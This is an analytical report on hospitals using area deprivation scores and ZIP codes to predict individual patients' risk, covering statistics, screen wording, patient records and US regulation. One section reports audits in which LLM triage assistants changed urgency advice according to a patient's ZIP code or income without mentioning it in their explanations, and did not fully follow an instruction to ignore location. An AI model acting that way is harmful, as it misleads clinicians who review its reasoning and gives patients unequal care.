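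The difference in brackets can't exceed the index of dissimilarity, however the areas are divided into flagged and unflagged. Demographers use this index to measure segregation. It is the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to have the same spread across areas. Splitting areas into smaller ones can raise the index but never lower it. Moving from ZIP codes to block groups makes the residents of each area more alike, which reduces the ecological error, but it can also make race easier to predict from an address.

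Leaving race out, as PREVENT does, therefore doesn't keep its influence out of the predictions. Rajkomar and colleagues do not recommend "unawareness", the principle that a model should not use group membership, because complex models can reconstruct a missing trait from other data and removing inputs may make predictions worse for everyone. Samorani and colleagues tested scheduling methods that ignore race and methods that use it. Those that ignored race did not achieve both fairness and efficiency. A schedule that minimised the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest removed the racial gap in waiting times with similar efficiency. Whether a hospital may lawfully schedule this way is a separate question, but it cannot measure the gap unless it records patients' race.

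### Fair between areas, wrong within them

Hospitals often check fairness with the neighbourhood index they already have on file. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the University of California, Davis, examined a model that helps to select patients for care management. The team compared predicted with actual emergency visits and unplanned admissions by race, gender and location, using the Area Deprivation Index and a Californian index for location. Comparing results by neighbourhood index can show whether a model underestimates risk for deprived neighbourhoods as a whole, but not whether it does so for poor people in rich neighbourhoods.

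Suppose a hospital serves two areas with 1,000 patients each. In both areas, the risk of readmission is 10% for well-off patients and 30% for poor ones, but the model's only input is the patient's area. Patients with a predicted risk of 15% or more get a home visit.

| Patients | Number | True risk | Predicted risk | Home visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off, rich area | 900 | 10% | 12% | No |
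| Poor, rich area | 100 | 30% | 12% | No |
| Well-off, poor area | 500 | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Poor, poor area | 500 | 30% | 20% | Yes |

The model correctly predicts the number of readmissions in each area, 120 in the rich one and 200 in the poor one. But its predictions are badly wrong when patients are grouped by their own circumstances. It predicts 112 readmissions among the 600 poor patients, and 180 of them are readmitted. Every visit goes to the poor area, which seems to favour poor patients, but the 100 poor patients in the rich area get no visits despite having three times the risk of their neighbours.

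The area comparison was almost bound to come out well, because a logistic regression with a separate term for each area always matches the observed total for that area in its training data. Testing it by area on similar patients mostly confirms that the model was fitted correctly. A fairness check has to group patients by something the model doesn't use, such as their answers to questions about money. Collecting those answers first also avoids relying on poor patients' records, which are often less complete. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites an asthma model whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest quarter of socioeconomic status. Relevant records were missing for 41% of those children, compared with 24% of better-off ones.

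### Language models and the patient's address

A chatbot or triage assistant built on a large language model can respond to a ZIP code in a patient's message, even though it has no address field and no published weight for a hospital to inspect. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same account of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent assessment in anyone. Wong then added one sentence with a ZIP code, drawn from six pairs of richer and poorer areas. The New York pair was the Upper East Side, with a median household income of $158,677, and part of the South Bronx, with $24,086.

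Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of its answers for the poorer ZIP codes and 63.7% for the richer ones. The rate was higher for the poorer ZIP code in all six pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 64 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini showed a gap of 2 percentage points, but the difference was in the expected direction in only two pairs.

None of 2,100 Gemini answers to messages with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost or location, so a nurse who read the explanations would have seen no sign of the difference. An instruction to ignore where the patient lives only reduced the gap to 5.8 points. Patients from richer areas lost out, because everyone with these symptoms should be seen urgently. With a harmless headache, the same tendency would leave people from poorer areas with needless emergency bills. Wong tested a single set of symptoms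 on models from the cheaper tiers, so the size of the gap may differ for other complaints or stronger models.

A model that bases its advice on a ZIP code alone is using the neighbourhood as a stand-in for the patient's own circumstances, and nobody decided that it should. When patients state their circumstances themselves, changing the advice can be reasonable, since someone without insurance may be unable to see a specialist next week. But many of the changes researchers have found have no such explanation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test by Omar and colleagues of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in who the patient was. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients described as having high incomes. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted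 Gastroenterology*, the odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients with bowel complaints as for the comparison group. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that the Chinese model Qwen included the experts' preferred diagnosis in its top three in 98.3% of answers when an anxious patient had little education, and in 30.8% when the patient was highly educated.

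The direction of the bias depends on the task. Wong's models sent patients who said they were uninsured to the emergency room more often than privately insured ones. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, models choosing between patients gave lower priority to those of low social status. A hospital that plans to rank a waiting list can therefore learn little from testing a model on one patient at a time.

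Some models also make the ecological error in the text they produce. *Same child, different risk* found that nearly all of the seven models it tested assigned a higher risk of obesity to the low-income child. It warns that models may confuse patterns in populations with an individual's biological risk, particularly when race is involved.

Many of these audits report how often an answer changes when a patient detail changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely compare this with how often the answer changes when the same request is repeated. If a model recommends the emergency room 70% of the time, two identical requests will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In one audit the paper reviews, changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model, but those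 figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers to identical requests differ.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, 2026) reduced this problem by switching off random sampling. They asked ten open models to rate the urgency of children's emergency visits, then added one detail at a time, such as a high-deprivation neighbourhood or a lack of insurance. They instructed the models to ignore these details. Across all the details, the rating changed in 16.0% of cases for one small general model and in 5.3% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. Ratings from larger models and medical models did not consistently change less often.

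A hospital can run its own version of Wong's test. Staff send the model the same case many times, first unchanged and then with ZIP codes from rich and poor areas, and compare how often it recommends each action. The test needs many answers. With 150 for each of two ZIP codes and a rate near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, almost as big as Gemini's gap. With 900 for each, as Wong had for Gemini, it is about 4 points. If the task doesn't require the address, it is simpler to delete it before sending the text to the model.

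### The objection that every prediction reasons from groups

A defender of using addresses can reply that every clinical risk estimate applies a group's rate to one person. Economists call it statistical discrimination to judge a person by a group's average because group membership is easier to observe than the trait that matters. Using age in a heart risk calculator fits that description as well as using a ZIP code does.

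This shows that group data can sometimes inform a prediction about one person, but not which group to use. The man with heart failure belongs to many groups with different rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. If he were a better-off patient at Hospital B, his risk would be 17.2% based on the whole discharged group, 22% based on residents of deprived areas and 14% based on better-off residents of deprived areas, and each figure would be correct for its group.

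The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. Narrower groups contain fewer patients, so their rates are less precise. An observed rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points in 1,000 patients and about 11.5 in 50. But Reichenbach's rule still counts against using the address alone when data on several hundred better-off and worse-off residents exist or would be easy to collect.

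People who object to statistical discrimination often say that patients should be treated as individuals. Medicine could not make predictions if this meant never using group averages, because that would rule out age and blood pressure as well as ZIP code. A more modest version asks clinicians to give proper weight to what they know about each patient. By that standard, a patient who has kept every appointment for ten years has a strong complaint if her ZIP code puts her in a double-booked slot. Wong adds that a clinician who adjusts for a patient's poor access to care can say so and be corrected, whereas a patient cannot contest an assumption that never appears in the answer.

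The duty to use better information when it is available is easier to apply, because a hospital can work out the cost. At Hospital B, visiting only the worse-off residents of deprived areas would save 500 home visits. Asking all 1,000 residents about their finances would cost $5,000 to $8,000, so asking saves money if a visit costs more than $10 to $16. This assumes that residents answer honestly and accurately, and short questionnaires miss a lot of financial strain. But even a questionnaire that found only half of the worse-off patients would identify people whom the hospital could not distinguish from their neighbours by address.

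The duty is weaker when a patient is unconscious or otherwise can't be asked, or has declined to answer. It also depends on what the prediction leads to. A mistaken phone call wastes a few minutes of a scheduler's time, while a mistaken double-booking wastes an hour of the patient's. Mistakenly assigning scarce help falls somewhere in between, because a case manager assigned to one patient is unavailable to another, as the Chicago team realised.

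### Scarce drugs, vaccines and payments

The argument changes when the aim is fairness between groups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some US states reserved part of their vaccine supply for areas that ranked high on a deprivation or vulnerability index, and some hospitals gave patients from such areas better odds in lotteries for scarce drugs. Sending more doses to an area because it has had more deaths and fewer doses is a decision about the area. It requires no assumption about any resident's income, so it does not commit the ecological fallacy.

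Giving priority to patients from deprived areas becomes the ecological fallacy if officials justify it as a way to reach poor people. Suppose a hospital has 100 courses of a drug for 400 eligible patients, 100 of them from deprived areas. A plain lottery gives everyone a 25% chance. A lottery that weights patients from deprived areas 1.5 times as heavily gives them a 33.3% chance and everyone else 22.2%. If half the patients from deprived areas are poor, compared with a fifth of the others, there are 110 poor patients. The expected number of poor patients who get the drug rises by only 9%, from 27.5 to 30, while the expected number of patients from deprived areas who get it rises by a third. The 60 poor patients who live elsewhere have a lower chance of getting the drug than under the plain lottery.

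Whether that is acceptable depends on the aim. If the aim is to make up for years of underinvestment in particular neighbourhoods, or to slow an infection that spreads between neighbours, the gain of a third is the relevant number and the losses are an accepted consequence of the policy. If the aim is to help people who cannot isolate at home or pay for care, a hospital should ask patients about those things when it has time. In an emergency it may not, and using the area figure then does a little good with almost no administrative work. The choice of index matters more here than in most predictions, because an allocation rule has no fitted weight to compensate for a bad ranking. A threshold at the 85th percentile of the Neighborhood Atlas version would have left out all of Washington, DC.

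Payments to hospitals and insurers raise a similar question. Medicare fines hospitals with high readmission rates, and researchers at the Regenstrief Institute argue that the calculation should adjust for patients' socioeconomic status. They warn that without this adjustment, fines could close or weaken the safety-net hospitals that poor patients rely on. Critics reply that such adjustments can excuse worse care for poor patients by lowering what the payer expects of the hospital.

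Area data suit payments better than bedside decisions because a hospital is paid for thousands of patients, and errors for residents above and below the area average largely cancel out. The errors cancel only if the hospital or insurer cannot choose its patients. Suppose a readmission costs $15,000 and an insurer receives $3,300 for each resident of a deprived area to cover a 22% risk. If the risks match those at Hospital B, the insurer gains an average of $1,200 on each better-off resident it enrols and loses $1,200 on each worse-off one. A payment meant to bring care to poor neighbourhoods would then reward insurers for enrolling the residents who need care least.

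## Presenting the figure to clinicians and deciding who answers for it

A payment formula covers thousands of patients at once, but a nurse at discharge sees a number beside one patient's name. The wording on the screen largely determines whether she reads that number as a fact about the patient or about his neighbourhood.

### What the screen should say

The man with heart failure lives in a block group at the 82nd percentile of deprivation, in a tract where 30% of residents are poor, and the discharge model estimates his readmission risk at 22%. Software could mislead the nurse about each of these figures.

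| Misleading wording | What the nurse may wrongly conclude | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Social risk: HIGH | He is short of money, food or housing. | In this patient's census tract (about 4,000 people), 30% of residents were poor in 2020–2024. Nobody has asked this patient about money. |
| Patient ADI: 82 | He scored 82 out of 100 on his own circumstances. | This patient's block group (about 1,300 people) ranks as more deprived than 81% of US block groups (2023 index). |
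| Readmission risk 22% (low socioeconomic status) | He is at risk because he is poor. | Readmission risk 22%. For similar patients from less deprived areas it is 16%. The difference comes from the address on file. |

The accurate versions name the area and give its population and the date of the data. Naming the area matters most, because "social risk" normally refers to a patient's own circumstances. In the community health centres, that label would have been wrong for 69% of the patients in flagged tracts. The population shows how many other people the figure describes. The date helps if the man moved last year or the area's main employer has closed since the survey. If the geocoder found only a post office box, the screen should show no figure.

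A nurse with a few minutes per patient won't read three sentences about a census tract. The default display could be as short as "Area poverty: 30%", with the rest one click away, because the word "area" prevents the worst misreading, which is that the figure describes the patient. A red banner beside the patient's name can undo that careful wording by presenting the neighbours' poverty in the same way as a drug allergy.

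There is little evidence on how well decision support that uses social data works. Shah, Dobes and colleagues (2024) drew on 78 publications and interviews with seven researchers, clinicians and patient advocates to write *Trust and Patient-Centeredness Workgroup*, an action plan for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found no common measures for judging such tools, and their plan does not include an experiment on how clinicians read a neighbourhood score.

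Before launch, a hospital can test the wording by giving nurses the same invented case, half with "Social risk: HIGH" and half with the sentence about the tract, and asking what they would write in the notes. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second would record financial hardship, a test with about 80 nurses in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital can also ask the nurses how likely the patient is to have a social risk and compare their answers with its own screening results. In the health centres, the correct answer for a patient from a flagged tract was about 31%.

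### A reason to ask the patient

The action plan is about patients' own circumstances, and it distinguishes a social risk from a health-related social need, which reflects the patient's priorities. A patient may report several risks but want help with only one. A neighbourhood score gives clinicians even less reason to act than a reported risk does, because it shows neither whether the patient has a risk nor whether the patient wants help.

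Some of the tools in the plan show what would go wrong if software skipped the question. One project, COHERE, alerts staff at community health centres to a patient's known social risks and suggests changes to the treatment of high blood pressure or diabetes. For a diabetic patient who lacks food, it might suggest discussing meal planning or referring them to a food bank. If the tract's deprivation score triggered the same alert, most of the patients receiving that advice would have enough to eat. Shah and colleagues also mention diabetic patients who have no refrigerator for their insulin, which a doctor needs to know before prescribing and which no index includes.

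Another project looks for warning signs in the patient's own record. If asthma worsens in a patient who has stopped taking the medication, the patient may have lost a job or insurance, and the doctor can then switch to a cheaper drug. The neighbourhood figure works best as a weaker sign of this kind, which can prompt the nurse to ask the man how he will collect his prescriptions and who can drive him to the clinic.

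Every patient should get the standard questions about food, rent and money, whatever their area figure, because many patients in need live outside the flagged areas. The figure can then help clinicians choose follow-up questions about transport or the nearest pharmacy.

### Keeping the area figure apart from the patient's answers

If software fills in a patient's missing answers from their address, the record no longer shows which entries came from patients, and any later check of the index becomes circular. In the health centres, the tract flag matched patients' real answers 48% of the time. If a clinic with 1,000 patients asked 400 of them and software filled in the other 600 from the flag, then at the same rate an analyst would find 192 matches among the patients who were asked and 600 among those who weren't. The index would appear to be right for 79% of patients.

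The record also needs different codes for "no", "not asked" and "declined to answer". The people interviewed for the action plan said that patients hold back because they don't know how the health system will use the information, or because they don't want a temporary problem in a permanent record. Filling in an answer for someone who declined overrides that choice, and the patient may never find out. The plan recommends that health systems explain who will see social data and why. The same explanation should cover any score that software calculates from a patient's address, since patients won't know it exists unless someone tells them.

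When the patient's answer and the area figure disagree, the screen should show the answer first, with its date. Answers can be wrong, and the short question about financial strain missed most cases in Indianapolis, so a "no" from a patient in a very poor area may justify asking again, but it doesn't justify changing the answer to "yes".

A free-text field beside the coded answers helps too. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which a baggage handler's job made it hard for him to manage his diabetes, but the notes recorded only that he was busy working. They also point out that prompts about missed appointments overlook patients who struggle with transport and still turn up.

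### Letting patients correct the record

Patients have to see an entry before they can dispute it. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a final federal privacy rule from November 2026 requires hospitals to give patients their records within 15 days and to transfer them to a personal health app free of charge. The rule also covers sharing records with social services, so a mistaken "low income" label could reach organisations outside the hospital.

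The privacy law, HIPAA, also lets patients ask a hospital to amend a record, but the hospital can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. It could refuse on that ground to change an 82 that correctly describes the block group, even if the man is well off, but not a note that wrongly describes him as "low income". Recording the neighbourhood score separately from statements about the patient therefore gives him a specific statement to challenge.

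The right correction depends on the mistake. If the software has the wrong address, staff should correct it and recalculate the score. If somebody has recorded the neighbourhood's poverty as the man's own, staff should delete the entry and find out who else received it. If the area figure is correct but the man isn't like his neighbours, the figure can stay, with his own answer shown above it.

In that last case, staff should not change the neighbourhood score to suit him, because the model's weight was fitted to that score. The nurse should instead be able to override the recommendation and record why. A patient who has kept his appointments for ten years could then be moved out of a double-booked slot the same day. The hospital can later count these overrides, and if most involve better-off patients from poor areas, it has a reason to refit the model.

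### Who can find the error

| Party | What it can find out | What it can't find out | What it should document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index publisher | Faults in the measures, weights and survey estimates | Whether a given resident is like the average | Survey years, method, margins of error, and the area sizes that suit the index |
| Software maker | How the tool uses the figure and how far it moves a prediction | The circumstances of patients whom nobody has asked | Index version, area size, address rules, weight, and accuracy with and without the figure |
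| Hospital | How wrong the predictions are for better-off and worse-off residents of the same areas | Details that the software maker keeps secret | Purpose, cut-off, results of its own checks, and the person who can switch the field off |
| Clinician | The patient's actual circumstances | How often the tool is wrong | The patient's answers and the reason for any departure from the recommendation |

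It is reasonable to hold each party responsible for the errors it could have found with acceptable effort. The Neighborhood Atlas warns against linking its index to tracts or ZIP codes, so a software company that does it anyway is responsible for the result. The Atlas's publisher is still responsible for the index's heavy dependence on home values, because a software company that buys a column of ranks can't see the scores behind them, and only the publisher can change the method.

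Most of the responsibility for the ecological error itself falls on the hospital, because only the hospital has patients' addresses and outcomes and can also ask them about their lives. The Chicago team discovered the effect of its ZIP codes because it could look at its own patients. A software company may know that its predictions are highly accurate on average across 200 hospitals without knowing whether they are accurate for the better-off residents of poor areas.

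A hospital with 25 beds can't survey enough patients to run the within-area check itself. The software company could collect answers from many small customers and run the check on the combined data. If it finds an error, it has to tell every customer, including those that sent no answers.

A clinician can correct only what she can see, though software makers can be tempted to leave the whole problem with her because their terms say that she makes the final decision. If the screen shows only 22%, she cannot know that six of those percentage points came from the patient's address. If the screen also shows how much the address contributed, and she knows that he has a good pension and a daughter with a car, she shares responsibility for what happens next, provided that the hospital allows her to depart from the recommendation.

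### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under the Act, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything from a paper checklist to a machine-learning model. Since May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes § 92.210 as central to the health department's response to a presidential order on AI.

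The rule is still in force in December 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in a Federal Register (2026) notice, which confirms that the rest of the regulation stands.

However, the federal government now enforces a narrower idea of racial discrimination. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for "disparate impact", meaning practices that unintentionally harm one racial group more than others. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately, without the usual public comment. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Section 92.210 remains, but Section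 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital whose ZIP code field unintentionally lengthens Black patients' waits is probably at less risk of federal action than it was a year ago.

It is also unclear whether a neighbourhood index counts as an input that measures race. The Social Vulnerability Index arguably does, because it includes the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities, while the Social Deprivation Index does not include race. This may matter little in practice, since almost every clinical model uses the patient's age or sex and so falls under the rule anyway.

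### The disclosure rule that is about to lapse

The federal government certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. One certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the facts that developers had to make available by the end of 2024, including whether a tool uses data on social determinants of health. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software.

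The requirements for predictive tools go further. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items, among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how its makers validated it and how well it performs. People in the industry call the list a "model card". Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

The model card requirement was the one US rule that would have directly shown a buyer that a prediction depended on neighbourhood data. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating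 AI. The final rule, issued in October 2026, dropped 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, according to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still removed the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

In early December 2026 the old decision support requirements still apply. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* put the decision support change in the earlier group. A hospital with certified software can therefore still look up the model card for each predictive tool, and it should save a copy before the end of the month.

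The cards never covered every tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. A model that a hospital builds for itself, as Chicago did, needs no card. A simple rule that labels everyone in a deprived tract "high risk" may not count as predictive, because the definition refers to models that learn relationships from example data. Yet such a rule is the most likely to treat the area figure as the patient's own trait.

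### The Food and Drug Administration's guidance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision support that meets four conditions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This January 2026 guidance replaces a 2022 version and is not legally binding.

The fourth condition matters most for neighbourhood data. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the maker must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A screen that shows how much the address added to the man's 22% helps a nurse do this, but the label "Social risk: HIGH" doesn't, because she can't tell what it is based on.

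The condition only helps determine whether the software is a device. Software that meets all four conditions reaches hospitals without FDA review, even if its recommendations are wrong for people who differ from their neighbours. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The 2016 law separately excludes administrative software, including appointment scheduling, so the device rules do not cover a double-booking tool.

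### Federal support for asking patients

From 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) required hospitals in its inpatient quality reporting programme to screen patients by asking them about problems with food, housing, transport, utilities and personal safety. In March 2025 CMS withdrew its earlier guidance on social needs, which TechTarget's *Can SDOH screening perform better than the SVI and ADI?* describes as guidance to screen patients. Later that year CMS removed the screening measures from the hospital programme.

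Hospitals may still screen patients, but they now have more reason to rely on addresses, because addresses are free and asking patients takes staff time. While screening was compulsory, a hospital could check its neighbourhood index against answers it already had. Now that check is an extra expense, and a hospital that stops screening can no longer find out whether its index is misleading.

The old requirement had weaknesses. Most of the people interviewed for the 2024 action plan said hospitals had started screening because of it but had done little with the answers. One worried that the questions had become a box to tick, with staff hardly looking at the patient. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *Individual Social Risk Screening Provides Better Assessment of Outpatient Healthcare Needs* (2025), also lists cost and stigma as obstacles. So some of the screening that disappears will have been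 poor. A hospital that now screens only a random sample of patients, but does so carefully and acts on the answers, could end up with better evidence than it had under the mandate.

The researchers who compared neighbourhood indices with an 88-item preoperative survey responded to the withdrawal by calling for policy to include patient-level assessment. None of the US rules above requires a hospital to prefer a patient's answer to a neighbourhood score.

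### A German rule on address scores

German law addresses this problem directly, though not for medicine. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 2018, covers scores that predict a person's behaviour and help a company decide on a contract, such as a loan. The company may not base the score on address data alone. If it uses the address at all, it must tell the person beforehand and keep a record of the notice.

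In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it, so the agency can't leave every duty to the lender. By analogy, a company that sells clinics a score that predicts missed appointments might be responsible for the score if the clinics' schedulers always follow it, although the court has not ruled on such a case.

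The ban on scores based only on an address would rule out the crudest hospital tools, such as a flag for financial strain that uses only the patient's tract. It would still allow any model with one more input, such as age. The duty to tell people is probably more useful, since a patient who knows that her address affects her score can object that it misrepresents her.

### Would any of these rules catch the error?

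The model at Hospital B is a hard test because it is accurate on average. It predicts a 22% risk for everyone from deprived areas, but the true risk is 14% for the 500 better-off residents and 30% for the 500 worse-off ones.

Section 92.210 would lead the hospital to look for differences by race, sex, age or disability, but not by income. A check by race might reveal only part of the problem. Say that 300 of the worse-off residents and 200 of the better-off ones are Black, and that race makes no difference to risk once income is taken into account. Then 118 of the 500 Black patients come back, or 23.6%, compared with 102 of the 500 others, or 20.4%. The model's 22% is 1.6 percentage points too low for Black patients and 1.6 too high for the others. The 3.2-point gap is a fifth of the 16-point gap between worse-off and better-off residents. With 500 patients in each group, its margin of error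 is about 5 points, so the hospital would probably conclude that the model works equally well for both groups.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it would reveal at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 (45 CFR 92.210) | In force | A small racial gap that could be due to chance |
| Certification rule (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)) | In force, with the model cards due to end on 27 December | That the model uses a deprivation index, and that it performs well on average |
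| FDA guidance | Final since January 2026 | At best, how much the address adds to each patient's risk |
| HIPAA access and amendment | Final rule on 15-day access issued in November 2026 | The patient's own score, which the hospital can decline to change if it is right for the area |

None of them would catch it. The model card comes closest, because a careful buyer would learn from it that the model contains an area figure, which is a reason to run the within-area check. But the card's performance figures would make that check seem less necessary, since they would be identical at Hospital A, where the neighbourhood figure is right for every resident.

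A hospital can use its contract to cover what the rules leave out. The contract can require the software company to keep supplying the facts from the model card after December, to give notice before an update that changes the index or area size, and to show on screen how much the address contributed to each prediction. It can also make payment depend on the results of a within-area check in the first year, and include the questions to patients in the price.
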